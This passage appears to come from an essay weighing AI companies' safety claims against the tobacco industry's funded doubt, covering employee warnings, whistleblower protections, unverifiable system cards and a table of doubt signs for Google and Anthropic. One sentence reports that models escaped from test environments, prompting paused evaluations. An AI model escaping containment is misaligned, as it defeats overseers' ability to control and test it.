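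Some employees of AI companies have raised concerns themselves. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning of the dangers of AI, and that some had quit in protest. In August, an unnamed source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers", though one source cannot show how many employees agree. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, because their models had escaped from test environments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote on social media that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026).

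Speaking out still carries some risk, though less than it did for Jeffrey Wigand, the Brown and Williamson whistleblower. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but it may not help someone with only a general worry. Even with legal protection, employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet.

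Outsiders still cannot check the most important claims. No independent scientist can buy Model 2 and examine it, as a chemist could with a packet of Camels. A system card describes only the tests a company chose to run and report. Anthropic says that Model 2 was a smaller advance than its earlier Mythos model, but the public cannot verify this.

### Testing for doubt and alarm

Two cases show how well the signs of funded doubt in the tobacco industry apply to AI. In 2020 Reuters reported on leaked documents in which Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the Reuters report and add that researchers on certain topics had to consult the company's policy and public relations teams. In the second case, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards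 described there.

| Sign of funded doubt | Google's advice, 2020 | Anthropic's report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Names no result that would change its mind | Unclear | Not present, since the conclusion depends on stated safeguards |
| Treats welcome and unwelcome findings differently | Present | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Avoids the disputed question | Not present, since staff did study the effects of AI | Not present |
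| Differs between public and private | Present, as the leak showed | Outsiders cannot tell |

The signs apply fairly well to Google. They show that it wanted to influence how its scientists described AI, but not that it was hiding a known harm. Many other employers also check what their staff publish.

These signs are much less useful for judging Anthropic. Its report shows none of the signs that outsiders can check, but they were drawn from people who minimised a risk, so the report would look the same if the company were exaggerating the danger to impress investors. The signs also cannot detect a subtler problem. Anthropic's conclusion that no pause was necessary suited it commercially and rested on tests that outsiders could not repeat.

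Reversing the first sign to look for bought alarm means asking what finding would reassure the person giving the warning. Clarence Little's failure to name a result that would change his mind counted against him because researchers already had several feasible ways to test whether smoking was harmful. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can't point to an equivalent test, since even decades without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. An honest sceptic has the same difficulty naming a finding that would justify alarm. In the AI debate, failing to name a decisive result is therefore a poor guide to who is sincere.

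The sign remains useful for harm to chatbot users, because researchers could compare large numbers of users and non-users. Kayser-Bril reports that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. They may have been right, and a defendant is entitled to make that argument. But an AI company that made the same argument about its chatbot while refusing researchers the data they needed to settle it would be acting much as the tobacco industry did.
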